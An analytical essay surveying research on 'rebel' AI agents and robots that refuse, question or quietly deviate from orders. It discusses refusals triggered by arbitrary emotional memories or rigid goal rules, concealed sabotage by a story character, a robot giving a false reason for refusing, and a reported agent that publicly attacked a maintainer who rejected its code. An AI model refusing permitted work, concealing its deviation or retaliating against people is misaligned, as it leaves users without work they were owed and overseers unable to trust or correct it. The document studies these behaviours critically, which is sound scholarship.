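In the simplest version, the box means nothing to the agent. The agent perceives the driving course as a whole, which it "enjoys", and continues to the target in a slightly better mood. In another version, the agent has happy associations with the box, so its mood improves and it again completes the trip.

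In the remaining version, which ends in rebellion, the agent has a bad memory connected with the box, and seeing the box puts it in a negative mood. Coman and colleagues draw on psychological research that links negative emotions to a focus on detail, so their agent largely ignores the driving course and notices the colour of the cones. The colour resembles that of the box and reminds the agent of a sad event, such as a collision. The agent's mood worsens until it reaches a rebellion threshold.

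The order, the route and the objects are the same every time, and only the memories differ. A user who didn't know about the box couldn't predict the refusal. This may be welcome in a game, since people also react to things for private reasons. It would be alarming in a rescue vehicle, because the colour of a traffic cone is irrelevant to whether the rescue is a good idea.

The link between a memory and a good reason to refuse can be even weaker than that. To avoid building a full model of personality, Coman and colleagues suggested that users could tell agents how to feel. A user would click on the box and type "sad", and the agent would store the association even if nothing bad had ever happened near a box. Different users would then produce agents with different "emotional baggage". A person's unchecked statement would thus give the agent grounds for refusing, whereas in the ledge dialogue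 such a statement removed them.

Whether an agent detects grounds to rebel also depends heavily on how the program measures the similarity between scenes. Two scenes may contain different objects, and one may be a whole room while the other is a single table. As a simplification, Coman and colleagues suggest treating a scene as a collection of objects and ignoring where they stand. A cup on a table and a cup on the floor beside an overturned table might look much the same to such an agent. They hope that agents could later match scenes by meaning, so that any quarrel would cause stress, whatever objects were nearby.

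Coman and colleagues report no experiment in the 2015 paper and do not say how high the rebellion threshold should be. Aha and Coman later gave a one-line example in which the agent rebels if its discontent exceeds five. Such a threshold is easy to program, but someone still has to decide what would raise the agent's discontent above it.

### Goal expectations

*Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) describes an agent that looks for conflicts among its own goals, without using emotions or safety rules. Once the agent has achieved a goal, it expects the goal to stay achieved, at least for a while, unless it or another agent does something to undo it. The paper calls this a goal expectation, and it also covers goals that were already true at the start, such as keeping a living plant alive.

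If the agent sees that an achieved goal is no longer true, it records a violation and becomes more careful. Before pursuing each remaining goal, it infers whether doing so would undo another achieved goal. If so, it tells the human that it is rebelling, deletes that goal from its agenda and carries on with the rest. The rationale is that if an agent has achieved two goals and achieving a third would undo both, it is justified in rejecting the third, other things being equal.

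Mohammad and colleagues tested the idea with the herbicide problem of Boggs and colleagues. A robot has to remove invasive plants while preserving native ones, but each spray also hits the neighbouring squares, and dead plants do not grow back. Mohammad and colleagues wanted a basis for rebellion that did not depend on a utility score or on the random draw in the earlier work.

Their worked example has five goals: remove two invasive plants and preserve three native ones. Three are achieved at the start because all the native plants are alive. The robot sprays at square (3,2) and kills an invasive plant, but also a native one at (4,3), which violates a goal expectation. It then moves to (1,4), where spraying would remove the other invasive plant. It infers that the herbicide might also kill the native plants at (0,4) and (1,5), so it refuses to spray. It finishes with three goals achieved.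 A standard agent sprays at both places, kills every native plant and finishes with two.

The example looks less favourable to the rebel if one also counts the results of spraying elsewhere or not at all.

| Where the robot sprays | Invasive plants removed | Native plants alive | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| (3,2) only, as the rebel does | 1 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| (1,4) only | 1 | 1 | 2 of 5 |
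| Both, as the standard agent does | 2 | 0 | 2 of 5 |

The rebel does better than the standard agent, but no better than a robot that never left its starting square, because its first spray achieved one goal and undid another. An agent that can predict the herbicide's effect at (1,4) could presumably have predicted it at (3,2) too, but the rebel starts checking only after something has gone wrong, and in this world that delay means the permanent loss of a plant.

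The delay makes more sense as part of the learning that Mohammad and colleagues had planned. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that herbicide affects only the plant it targets. It cannot foresee that spraying will kill the native plant at (4,3), but it can notice afterward that the result differs from its prediction. A second layer of the program would then examine a record of the agent's reasoning and correct its description of spraying. The robot could use the corrected description to judge later goals, and would rebel for better reasons.

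Mohammad and colleagues did not test this learning in their 2020 experiment. They gave the agent a model of the herbicide problem and compared its performance with that of an equivalent agent that never rebelled. They placed plants at random on a six-by-six grid and varied the number of goals from 1 to 20, with 100 scenarios for each number, or 2,000 in all. The rebel agent achieved a higher percentage of its goals, but the researchers call the results preliminary.

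The result is not very surprising, because the experiment measured almost the same thing that the rule protects. Each native plant and each invasive plant counts as one goal. Refusing to spray raises the total if the spray would kill more native plants than invasive ones, leaves it unchanged if the spray would kill equal numbers, and can lower it only if the spray would kill more invasive plants.

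That last case exposes a weakness in the rule. Suppose one spray would kill two invasive plants and one native plant, and there is no better place to spray from. Spraying would raise the number of goals achieved from one of three to two. A robot that has already recorded a violation will still reject both removal goals, because each would undo the goal of preserving the native plant. It therefore finishes with one goal achieved, while the standard agent finishes with two.

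The robot protects the native plant because that goal is already achieved. It has no information that the plant is endangered, that its loss would be permanent, or that somebody else can pull up the invasive plants later, although one could defend the refusal on those grounds. It would protect a trivial goal just as firmly. A cleaning robot with the same rule might finish a floor and then refuse to carry a first-aid kit across it because its wheels would leave marks.

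Mohammad and colleagues recognise that the agent doesn't always need to reject a new goal. It could instead look for a different plan that achieves the new goal without undoing the old ones.

### What the agents need to know and what they miss

If an employee told the delivery robot to leave a parcel against the fire exit, its response would depend on how it detects grounds to rebel. It would decline under the rules of Briggs and Scheutz if a designer had written a rule that blocking an exit may harm someone. It would decline under the emotional memories of Coman and colleagues if it had strong enough bad associations with a blocked exit or something that looked like one. It would decline under the goal expectations of Mohammad and colleagues if a clear exit were one of its goals, but only after it had already undone some other goal by accident.

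All three robots could therefore block the exit without objecting, one because it lacks the hazard rule, another because it has no relevant memory, and the last because it has no goal concerning exits. Adding the missing item is easy once somebody has thought of it. Gaps are easier to notice in hazard rules, which people can read, than in a store of memories. Goal expectations save designers the most work, because the agent derives its objections from goals it already has and a model of its actions, but it cannot detect harms that its goals do not mention.

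They also differ in how far ahead the agent looks. The agent with emotional memories reacts to its present situation. The Nao considers the possible effects of the requested action, and the herbicide robot considers what its plan for a new goal would do to its old ones. Looking ahead helps only if the agent looks far enough, as the simulated rescue vehicles of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues show. Their utilitarian vehicle decides whether to detour by estimating its score at the moment it picks up the extra victim. The estimate therefore omits the assigned victim's death if the delay would cause it after that moment. The dutiful vehicle checks for such a death. Its check resembles a goal expectation, but it protects a goal the vehicle has accepted but not yet achieved.

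None of the three methods gives the agent much understanding of the person who issued the order. The Nao represents that the person wants it to move one metre and what authority the person has, but not the reason for the order. Mirsky argues that intelligent disobedience should take into account the plan that an order serves. Besides knowing its mission, a guide robot would need a theory of mind, meaning a model of what its handler is trying to do and is likely to do next. With this, the robot at the fire exit might work out that the employee only wants the parcel out of the rain, and suggest another dry place.

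Orders with both good and bad effects are difficult for all three. Suppose someone has collapsed, and the delivery robot has to block the fire exit for a minute to bring a defibrillator. Under the rules of Briggs and Scheutz, the robot may decline an order that could cause harm, whatever the benefit. The person giving the order can only argue that the harm won't happen, for instance by promising to keep the exit clear. An agent with goal expectations would reject the delivery because it undoes an achieved goal, even though a life is at stake. The agent with emotional memories might go either way, depending on whether the defibrillator or the blocked exit triggers the stronger emotion. To handle the case properly, the robot would have to weigh a small risk to many people against a large benefit to one.

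## Whom rebellion is directed against and who starts it

Whom an agent rebels against is a separate question from whose behaviour is in dispute. Suppose an employee stacks boxes against the fire exit, then tells the delivery robot to leave a parcel there too. The robot could refuse to leave the parcel, or it could object to the boxes. The employee is the Interactor in both cases, because both objections are directed at the employee, but the refusal concerns the robot's own behaviour and the objection to the boxes concerns the employee's.

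### Kinds of Interactor

The Interactor's authority affects what a refusal means. In the rules Briggs and Scheutz wrote for their robot, a superior's wish creates an obligation, so the robot needs a reason to decline. A teammate usually has no such claim, so refusing one may only mean declining to do a favour, rather than disobedience as it would be with a commander. Aha and Coman call both "rebellion", so the term alone doesn't distinguish between them.

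A refusal can also affect how people see the robot's rank. Mirsky suggests that an agent that departs from a human's command in order to prevent harm or better serve a shared goal may appear to have more status and power than a fully compliant one. Part of this is expert power, the influence a person gains by showing competence. The effect probably depends on the robot having been given a command, since a robot that tells a teammate it is too busy to help is not exceeding its rank.

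The Interactor can be another machine. In an example from Boggs and colleagues, a herbicide drone is about to spray an endangered plant that it can't see. A second drone that can see the plant may warn the first and tell it that it should rebel. By objecting to what a fellow drone is doing, the second drone rebels against an equal. If the first drone then refuses to spray, it rebels against a superior, the operator who gave the order.

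A group can also be the Interactor, as in Cara's version of the Asch experiment. The majority gives no orders, but its agreement pressures her to conform. A robot would be in a similar position if its four teammates all reported a clear corridor but its own sensors detected smoke.

An agent may also refuse one person in order to obey another, so an act is a rebellion only in relation to a particular Interactor. Hiatt, Khemlani and Trafton (2012), in *An explanatory reasoning framework for embodied agents*, describe a robot that guards a secure area. Employees with blue badges may enter, but visitors with orange badges need an employee to escort them. Laura, an employee, arrives alone with an orange badge. The robot guesses that she has forgotten her usual one, and she confirms it, but the robot still refuses to let her in. If Laura has asked to enter, the robot is rebelling against her in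 Aha and Coman's broad sense, but it is obeying whoever set the rule.

### Inward and outward rebellion

Rebellion is inward-oriented when the dispute is about the rebel's own behaviour, and outward-oriented when it is about the Interactor's. "Inward" does not mean that the agent opposes itself. When Cara, as a small child, says "no" to her parents, her rebellion is inward because they disagree about what she will do. When she leads a protest campaign, her rebellion is outward because she objects to how the dominant group behaves.

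Most of the rebel agents that researchers have built are inward rebels. The Nao robot declined to walk, and the planning agents of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues sometimes decline tasks their users assign.

Boggs and colleagues distinguish the two slightly differently, by whether the rebel seeks to change its own behaviour or somebody else's. They class their drone's rebellion as inward because the drone stops pursuing the goal it was given. But the drone also suggests other goals and asks the operator to choose one, so it is trying to change the operator's behaviour as well. Almost any refusal would look partly outward by this test, since a rebel usually wants the Interactor to withdraw the order. Classifying a rebellion by what the disagreement is about gives a clearer answer. The drone and its operator disagree about where the drone should spray, so the rebellion is inward.

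In some episodes, an agent both changes its own behaviour and objects to another's, as when the warehouse robot stops and warns its partner about the obstacle. An observer could classify the stop and the warning separately, which is more informative than choosing one label for the whole episode.

### The patrol robot

Aha and Coman's examples of outward rebellion include a robot that decides whether to tell a person that they are departing from expected behaviour. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton (2011) gave the robot a way to work out why a teammate had done something unexpected. *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013) describes the robot and the experiment in more detail.

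In one scenario, a robot and a woman on patrol have orders to go to the south area next. New orders then send them west, but when they finish at their current location, the woman heads south anyway.

The robot first assumes that she will do what it would do with the same knowledge, so it expects her to go west. When she turns south instead, it simulates her thinking with several different sets of beliefs, looking for one that would lead her south. It finds that she would go south if she remembered the old orders instead of the new ones, so it reminds her that the orders have changed.

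Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton compared this robot with two others. One pointed out any difference between the person's action and the expected action, without explaining it, and the other simply followed the person. Thirty-five participants watched videos of all three and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Robot | Response to the unexpected action | Intelligence | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Works out the likely cause and responds to it | 6.24 | 5.67 |
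| Simple correction | Points out the difference | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Blind following | Assumes the person is right | 2.81 | 3.28 |

All the differences between the robots were statistically significant. Participants preferred even the blunt correction to silence, but they were judging a robot that corrected somebody else. People might rate a robot lower when it corrects them, especially if they had a good reason for going south that the robot didn't know about. The ratings also measure impressions of the robots, not how well the teams patrolled.

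### Whether correcting someone is rebellion

It seems odd to call the patrol robot a rebel, because in the everyday sense it is more obedient than the woman. She wants to follow her orders but has forgotten them. The robot helps her do what she means to do, and it upholds the commander's decision.

Aha and Coman can reply that rebellion doesn't require a superior, and that the robot does challenge where the woman is going. Mirsky defines "intelligent disobedience" similarly broadly, and its lowest level includes software that offers corrections the user can accept or reject. But if every correction counts as rebellion, so do a spelling checker's, and the word no longer distinguishes disagreement from ordinary help.

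Another robot in Trafton and colleagues' work helps show where the limit might be. It listened to people telling a story and, after an interruption, predicted whether they had lost their place. If it predicted that they had, it repeated the last thing they had said. This reminder involves no objection, because the storyteller has stopped and wants to continue. The patrol robot goes a little further, since its teammate is already walking the wrong way.

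Outward rebellion could reasonably be limited to cases where the agent opposes something the other person actually intends. If the woman replies, "I know about the new orders, but I'm going south," and the robot still objects, they disagree, and its objection is clearly outward rebellion. If she says "Oh, thanks" and turns west, the robot has only reminded her. Aha and Coman use the term more broadly and count the robot as a rebel in both cases.

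The narrower test has a drawback for designers, because the robot often can't know before it speaks whether the person made a mistake or acted deliberately. It has to guess from its simulations, and the person's reply may show that it guessed wrong. Designers of a "mere reminder" system should therefore plan for the person to disagree.

### Ethical nudges

Aha and Coman's other outward example involves a moral disagreement. Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges* (2016), discuss whether designers should build companion robots that encourage their users to treat other people better. They take the term "nudge" from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who use it for subtle attempts to shape behaviour without laws or regulations. A robot might nudge its user subtly, by crossing its arms and tilting its head, or bluntly, by saying "please stop doing that".

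In one example, a child has been watching television alone for a long time while a parent works. The robot taps the parent to draw attention to the child. The parent might feel startled, or offended at the suggestion of bad parenting. In another example, children are playing together, and the robot smiles when they share toys. If a child refuses to share, the robot imitates a disappointed expression.

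The smile is hard to count as rebellion because the robot isn't objecting to anything. The disappointed expression is a better candidate because it shows disapproval of what the child is doing. Borenstein and Arkin distinguish positive nudges, such as rewards and encouragement, from negative ones that show disapproval. Aha and Coman cite the idea of nudging as a whole, but only negative nudges fit the definition of outward rebellion well.

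The toy example also shows why the Interactor need not be the robot's owner. A parent may have bought the robot to encourage sharing. The robot then opposes the child on the parent's behalf, much as the guard robot refuses Laura on behalf of whoever made the badge rule.

With the parent at work, the owner and the Interactor are the same person, and it matters whether that person agreed to the nudges. Borenstein and Arkin describe three designs:

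- Opt in: the robot nudges only if the user has chosen that setting, for example to receive reminders about giving to charity.
- Opt out: the robot nudges by default until the user turns the setting off.
- No way out: the user can't switch the nudges off, except by not buying or using the robot.

A user who opts in has asked for the nudges, so a robot that delivers them is following an instruction. It may still be opposing what the user wants at that moment. Someone who tells a friend "don't let me smoke tonight" may be annoyed when the friend obeys. Whether the robot is rebelling depends on whether one treats the earlier wish or the present one as the user's.

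If the owner cannot opt out, the designer has decided that the robot may oppose its owner whatever the owner thinks. This makes the outward rebellion much clearer but also much harder to justify. Borenstein and Arkin ask whether a robot's foremost obligation is to its owner or to society as a whole, but do not answer. They built no such robot, so their examples illustrate what outward rebellion could be but are no evidence that it would work.

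### Reactive and proactive rebellion

Aha and Coman also classify rebellion by who starts the exchange. Rebellion is reactive if the Interactor does, typically by making a request that the agent rejects, and proactive if the rebel does. They write that a proactive rebel objects to behaviour, attitudes or a general situation "rather than to specific requests".

Combining this with whose behaviour is in dispute gives four types, of which they name two.

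| | Interactor starts (reactive) | Rebel starts (proactive) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel's behaviour in dispute (inward) | Noncompliance: Cara says "no" to her parents' request | Nonconformity: Cara does not adopt the majority's wrong answer |
| Interactor's behaviour in dispute (outward) | No name, and no example in the 2017 paper | No name: the patrol robot corrects its teammate; Cara leads a protest campaign |

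Noncompliance means rejecting a request to adjust one's own behaviour, and nonconformity means declining to adjust it in order to fit in. Aha and Coman adapted both terms from research on social influence, which may explain why they have no counterparts in the lower row. In that research, people who comply or conform are responding to influence. An outward rebel is trying to influence somebody else, so its behaviour is not the opposite of complying or conforming.

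The outward, proactive category covers acts as different as a reminder about patrol orders, a campaign for a group's rights and a tap on a busy parent's shoulder. Anyone using the classification to compare agents would need further distinctions, such as how serious the disagreement is and whether the Interactor can ignore it.

In outward, reactive rebellion, an Interactor opens the conversation and the rebel objects to what that person is doing or proposing. A second scenario from the 2012 article by Hiatt and colleagues comes close. A robot on a ship is preparing to fight a fire when Sunny tells it that the fire in compartment A is out and a new one has started in compartment B. Laura then arrives and suggests they go to compartment A. The robot infers that she hasn't heard the news and tells her, and she suggests going to B instead.

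Laura starts the exchange, and the robot corrects her. However, she has proposed that they both go, so the exchange also concerns the robot's own behaviour. In a purer example, Laura would announce that she was going to compartment A alone, or ask the robot whether her plan looked right. The robot could then object to her plan without having any task of its own to refuse.

### The line experiment

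In the Asch case, Cara answers because the experimenter asks her to, so she does not seem to have started the exchange. Yet Aha and Coman class her answer as nonconformity, which makes it proactive. She also doesn't openly object to anyone's behaviour, since her protest is only implicit in her different answer.

One defence of the classification is that Cara's Interactor is the majority, not the experimenter. She does what the experimenter asks. She rebels, if at all, against the majority, which has asked her for nothing, so she isn't rejecting a request from her Interactor. This explains why the case is not ordinary noncompliance, but it does not show that Cara started the exchange, because the majority gave its wrong answer before she acted.

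A better defence starts from Aha and Coman's description of inward rebellion, which mentions both behaviour that an Interactor requests and behaviour that implicit norms dictate. Noncompliance could then mean rejecting a request, and nonconformity resisting an unspoken expectation, regardless of who spoke first. This is also closer to how social psychologists use "compliance" and "conformity".

Suppose an operator asks all five robots in the corridor for a report. Four say the corridor is clear, and the fifth reports smoke. The fifth robot has answered the operator's request but not conformed to the group. If the operator then tells it to match the others and it refuses to change its report, that is noncompliance, because it has rejected a request.

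### The engineer who stops work

Aha and Coman also class Cara's refusal to keep working on the flawed product as proactive. But somebody presumably assigned her the work, so her refusal sounds like rejecting a request.

Whether Cara's refusal is reactive depends on when the exchange began. If it began when she received the assignment, her supervisor started it and the rebellion is reactive. If it began when she went to the supervisor about the flaw, she started it. Boggs and colleagues describe reactive rebellion as happening after the Interactor issues a goal. By that description, Cara's refusal is reactive, and so is nearly every refusal of assigned work, however late it comes.

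Looking only at the latest conversation avoids this but has odd results of its own. A drone might accept an order to spray, fly for an hour, find an endangered plant at the target, and call its operator to refuse to continue. This refusal would be proactive because the drone made the call, but the same refusal would have been reactive if the drone had spotted the plant on a map when the order came in.

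Cara refuses to work in order to pressure the supervisor into delaying the release, and she will carry on if the supervisor agrees. The main dispute is therefore over the release date. Her demand for a delay is outward because the date is the supervisor's decision, and proactive because she raises the matter herself, without having been asked to approve the date. This is the combination one would expect from the 2017 classification. Her refusal to work is inward, and whether it is reactive still depends on whether the original assignment counts as a request.

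Aha and Coman's remark about "specific requests" supports this reading. Cara does not object to the engineering tasks themselves and would gladly do them later. If she had refused because the tasks were dangerous, she would have been rejecting the assignment, and "reactive" would fit better.

### Starting an exchange or rejecting a request

Aha and Coman's classification fits both difficult scenarios if "reactive" means rejecting a request the Interactor has made of the rebel, and "proactive" covers all other objections. The student resists an expectation that nobody has asked her to meet, and the engineer mainly objects to the release date.

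If "reactive" means responding to a request made of the rebel, the two dimensions are no longer independent. Such a request normally concerns the rebel's own behaviour, so nearly all reactive rebellion becomes inward. Only a few unusual cases are both outward and reactive, such as a robot that criticises a bad plan when asked to approve it. If "reactive" instead depends on who opened the conversation, all four combinations have clear examples, but the Asch case no longer belongs where Aha and Coman put it.

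An incident involving an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun shows that it can be unclear who acted first even when the facts are known. According to Cyber Magazine (2026), the agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a post that called him a hypocrite and accused him of keeping AI agents out of open-source software. The attack was outward, since it concerned Shambaugh's decision. The agent made the first contact, but it attacked in response to the rejection. Under the request-based definition, the attack was proactive because Shambaugh had not asked the agent to do anything.

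Who starts the conversation still matters to someone building an agent. An agent that only reacts can wait for an order and check it when it arrives, but a proactive one has to keep watching for problems when nobody has addressed it and decide which are worth an interruption. Mirsky notes that people may find interruptions intrusive or distracting, especially if they are frequent or come at inconvenient moments. Mirsky's early examples of proactive support include Microsoft's Clippy, the office assistant that offered help before users asked. The patrol robot's teammate might also find it intrusive if it challenged every unexpected turn.

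## Open refusal, questioning and quiet deviation

A delivery robot that objects to an employee's order to leave a parcel against a fire exit could explain why. It could also silently keep its gripper closed, or put the parcel down a few metres away and drive off. In either case, the employee would have to work out whether the robot had objected, misheard or broken down.

Aha and Coman note that an agent can express rebellion through verbal or non-verbal communication, or through its behaviour. A spoken objection can include a reason, while a display of distress usually shows only that something is wrong. If the agent changes its route, observers may not realise that anything is wrong.

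### Protest and displayed emotion

A robot's protest can affect the outcome by changing the person's mind. Briggs and Scheutz studied robotic displays of protest and distress in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014). The displays significantly affected whether the task was completed and how comfortable people felt ordering the robot to complete it.

Briggs and Scheutz continued this work with McConnell in *When Robots Object* (2015). According to Aha and Coman, the robot in these experiments objected to its task with increasing intensity. The study found evidence that verbal protest is useful, even when the robot doesn't speak the words aloud. This matters in a noisy warehouse, where a robot might have to show its objection on a screen.

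A robot's protest can change people's behaviour without being justified. If distress makes people hesitate, it may do so just as well when the robot has misjudged the danger. Briggs and Scheutz discuss the ethical pitfalls of using displays of emotion to influence people. Such a display doesn't require a model of emotion. A designer could make the delivery robot play a recorded whimper whenever an order broke its rule about fire exits.

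A stated reason gives the person something to answer. When the Nao robot at the ledge reported that there was no support ahead, the person could offer to catch it. If it had only trembled, the person would have had to guess what was wrong. In their work on how robots should reject commands, Briggs and colleagues argue that the wording matters too. An employee who hears "I can't leave it there" might check the robot's gripper, but one who hears "That would block the fire exit" would know to discuss the exit.

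Displays of emotion may also affect other machines. Aha and Coman suggest that agents could spread rebellion through emotional contagion, which they say might cause problems. For example, if delivery robots could catch alarm from one another, one faulty smoke sensor might stop every delivery in the building.

### A tool that refuses by gesture

In *The design and evaluation of a cooperative handheld robot* (2015), Austin Gregg-Smith and Walterio Mayol-Cuevas describe a robot they built that refuses without words. It is a powered tool with a flexible, cable-driven arm that can move in four independent ways. The user carries the tool to roughly the right place, and the robot moves its tip precisely. The robot also has information about what the finished task should look like, so it can point towards the next goal, avoid pointing at a wrong one, or refuse to act.

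Volunteers tried the robot on two tasks, aiming at points in space and picking up and placing objects. In the second task, they arranged red and black tiles in a set pattern, and the robot would not release a tile in the wrong place. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022) describes another refusal from the tile task. The robot has tracked progress, so when the user tries to pick up a black tile that the pattern doesn't need, it refuses and points to the red stack.

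The gesture refuses the action and suggests a better one. It doesn't give the reason, but a user with only two colours to choose from can easily guess it. A gesture would be less helpful in another of Mayol-Cuevas's examples, a smart drill that stops its user from drilling through a pipe. The drill may have information about the pipe from the building's plans that the user lacks. If it stops without explaining why, the user may think it has broken.

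The volunteers' reactions suggest that this confusion is a real problem. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tools Understand What You Want to Do, Help You Do It* quotes the researchers' account of a painting task in which users complained that the tool wouldn't go where they wanted. They often called it a mistake when the tool chose a different pixel from the one they had in mind. The complaints were most apparent in the semi-automatic mode, which required the most cooperation. Everyone preferred the fully automatic mode for painting, but opinions on tiling were split because some users liked having more control over where the tiles went.

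One user felt less responsible in the automatic mode because any mistake would be "the robot's fault". The user still had a large influence on how well the tool performed, so this was not entirely true. But the reaction suggests that people may check their own work less carefully when they use tools that refuse wrong actions.

### Going against the user on purpose

In a later experiment, a handheld robot deliberately worked against its users. In *Rebellion and Obedience* (Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas, 2019), participants copied a pattern of black and white blocks on a television screen. They pointed the robot at a block, pulled a trigger to pick it up and released the trigger to place it, while an eye tracker on the robot recorded where they looked.

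The researchers first collected 912 episodes of picking and placing from 16 people while the robot stayed still. They used this data to train a program that predicts a user's next choice from the previous four seconds of eye movements. The program predicted the right space 93% of the time just before the user placed a block, 80% of the time one and a half seconds before, and 64% of the time three seconds before. A random guess would have been right at most 25% of the time.

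A helpful robot could use such a prediction to move quickly to the space the user wanted. The rebellious version avoided that space and put the block in another that also fitted it. The task could still go ahead, but users found the robot frustrating.

Mayol-Cuevas argues that this frustration is useful to researchers. A robot can reliably avoid the space a user wants only if it has predicted that space correctly. If users are more frustrated when the robot works against its prediction than when it follows it, that is evidence that the predictions are accurate. Researchers need to compare the two cases because users of the 2015 tool were also frustrated when it went elsewhere without knowing what they wanted.

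This robot was following the researchers' instructions and had no objection to the user's choice, so it was hardly a rebel. But the experiment gives some idea of what it is like to work with a machine that departs from its user's wishes without saying why.

### Questioning an order

An agent can also object by asking a question. If the delivery robot asks, "Did you know this door is a fire exit?", it has neither refused the order nor put down the parcel, but the employee can tell that it sees a problem. "Which door?" may not be an objection, since the robot can ask that without having found anything wrong with the order.

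The herbicide drone described by Boggs and colleagues combines a question with an objection. It records the goal, its reason for rebelling, the endangered plants at risk and any alternative goals it can find, then sends its operator a message explaining the objection and offering the alternatives. This is more useful than a simple refusal because the operator can check the claim about the plants and choose an alternative without starting again.

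Asking first also protects against the robot's own errors. If the door is no longer a fire exit, the employee can say so, and the parcel is only a few seconds late. But asking only works if someone is available to answer and there is time to wait. When the warehouse robot's partner is walking backwards towards an obstacle, the robot should stop first and discuss it afterwards.

### Explicit and implicit rebellion

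Aha and Coman use examples, not a precise rule, to distinguish explicit from implicit rebellion. Cara's "no" to her parents is explicit because her anger is visible. Her answer in the line experiment is implicit because she never directly refuses or criticises anything. She only gives an opinion that differs from the majority's, and the protest has to be inferred.

Cara's parents could hear her "no", and the other participants in the line experiment can hear her answer just as clearly. Her anger when she said "no" showed that she was protesting, but her answer in the experiment could also come from someone who saw the lines differently and had no wish to oppose anyone.

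Boggs and colleagues interpret the distinction differently, calling rebellion explicit if it is visible and implicit if the agent keeps its disagreement internal. By that definition, Cara's answer in the line experiment would be explicit, although Aha and Coman give it as an example of implicit rebellion. Boggs and colleagues class their drone's rebellion as explicit because the drone both tells the operator that it wants to drop the goal and takes no action towards that goal. They don't discuss an agent that does only one of these.

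Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha give a third reading in *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative*, which is about characters in interactive stories. They call a rebellion explicit if it has an observable effect, rather than existing only in the agent's mind. (They call this distinction "focus" and the inward one "expression", which is the reverse of the 2017 usage.) One of their characters, a prisoner called Smith, takes revenge on a warden by secretly putting errors into the warden's accounts. They note that Smith hides his rebellion from the warden, yet they class it as explicit because his actions have changed.

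On this reading, a child's angry "no" and secret sabotage belong in the same category. That may be acceptable to someone analysing a plot, since the audience can see what Smith is doing. It is much less useful to the warden, or to an operator who wants to know whether a robot's objections will be visible.

The 2017 reading fits the terms best, because Aha and Coman call this dimension "expression" and an objection that stays inside the agent isn't expressed. A robot that disagrees with an order but silently carries it out has, at most, had grounds to rebel. The word "implicit" is confusing outside this dispute too. Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas use it for all the feedback their tool gives through the movements of its tip, including refusals, although a tool that won't let go of a tile is refusing openly.

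### Separating action, communication and concealment

Much of the confusion comes from using one pair of words for several things. It is clearer to ask separately:

- Does the agent act differently from what the Interactor asked for or expects?
- Does it communicate an objection?
- Does it conceal the objection or what it has done?

| Episode | Acts differently? | Communicates an objection? | Conceals anything? |
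|---|---|---|---|
| A robot protests, then does the task | No | Yes | No |
| The tile tool refuses a black tile and points to the red stack | Yes | Yes, by gesture | No |
| Cara disagrees with the majority in the line experiment | Yes | Only by implication | No |
| A drone takes a longer route and explains why if asked | Yes | Not until asked | No |
| Smith puts errors into the warden's accounts | Yes | No | Yes |
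| A robot disagrees but obeys in silence | No | No | Not necessarily |

An AI can deviate silently without trying to conceal it. A drone that takes a longer route without comment may not know that its operator cares, and will explain the detour when asked. Smith, by contrast, makes his errors hoping the warden won't notice. An operator can therefore learn about silent deviation by asking, but needs an independent check to discover concealed deviation.

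An agent can also state one objection while concealing another. For example, a robot might say it is refusing a task because the task is dangerous, when its real reason is that it would learn more from another task. An observer who looked only for explicit protest would notice the stated objection but might miss the real one.

### The detour around the water

Dannenhauer and colleagues use a delivery drone to show how an agent can depart from its operator's wishes without realising it. A remote operator orders the drone to deliver a package to a drop-off point and return to where it started. A body of water lies between the package and the drop-off point, and the operator expects the drone to fly straight across.

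The operator doesn't know that the drone considers flying over water dangerous. The drone plans a slightly longer route around the water, delivers the package and returns. If the two haven't discussed the plan, the drone can't know that the operator wanted direct flights.

Afterwards, the operator asks whether the drone was pursuing another goal. The drone says it wasn't, and that it took the most direct route given its preferences, avoiding the water because crossing it was too dangerous. The operator now knows that the drone did what it was told but judged routes by a different standard.

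Dannenhauer and colleagues call the detour an act of rebellion. This is doubtful, because the drone followed its order exactly and went against only a wish that nobody had told it about. One point in favour of calling it a rebel is that it could have flown straight across if it had judged the water safe. But it was comparing the water with a longer flight, not its own judgement with the operator's. The detour also fails the test that Arnold and colleagues set for true disobedience, because the drone had no information about any instruction that the detour would violate.

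If the operator had told the drone to fly straight there, it would more clearly be rejecting part of its order by going around the water, even though the package arrived. Some agents with built-in directives similarly keep the assigned goal but change how they reach it.

The block-copying robot avoided the user's chosen space because it had predicted that choice, whereas the drone had no information that anyone had chosen the direct route it avoided. In both cases, the person sees only a machine going somewhere unexpected.

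### Fire and low fuel

In another version of the delivery, the operator knows that the drone avoids water and expects the detour. When the drone reaches the water's edge, a large fire blocks its way. It flies around the other side instead and drops off the package. By then it has less fuel than expected, and the only feasible way home is across the water.

The operator can't see the fire. Dannenhauer and colleagues point out that an outside observer might reasonably suspect the drone of running its own errand, perhaps collecting a second package where it turned and delivering it on the far side of the water. The return flight also looks suspicious, because the drone has now done what it supposedly avoids.

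The drone has kept to its assignment throughout. It changed its route because of the fire, and flew over the water because that was the only way to return as ordered. The return flight looks rebellious only to someone who has learned to expect a detour. The operator in the earlier version, who expected direct flights, would have found it normal.

The drone's explanation could mislead the operator even though it is sincere. When asked why it crossed the water, the drone says it was low on fuel and its "desire to return home" outweighed its preference for avoiding water. This makes the return sound like the drone's own idea, but the operator had ordered the drone to return. A better answer would be that the drone did not have enough fuel to obey the order without crossing the water.

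The two versions also show why an explanation should indicate how strict a rule is. An operator told that flying over water was "too dangerous" might be alarmed if the drone did so on the next trip. If the drone had said that it avoids water when it has enough fuel to go around, the operator could have predicted both flights.

### Why both drones need to explain themselves

Both the detour and the fire call for an explanation. Without one, the operator might trust the first drone's routes too much, not knowing that the drone has a preference that will affect future deliveries. The operator might also trust the second drone too little, wrongly believing that it had abandoned its assignment.

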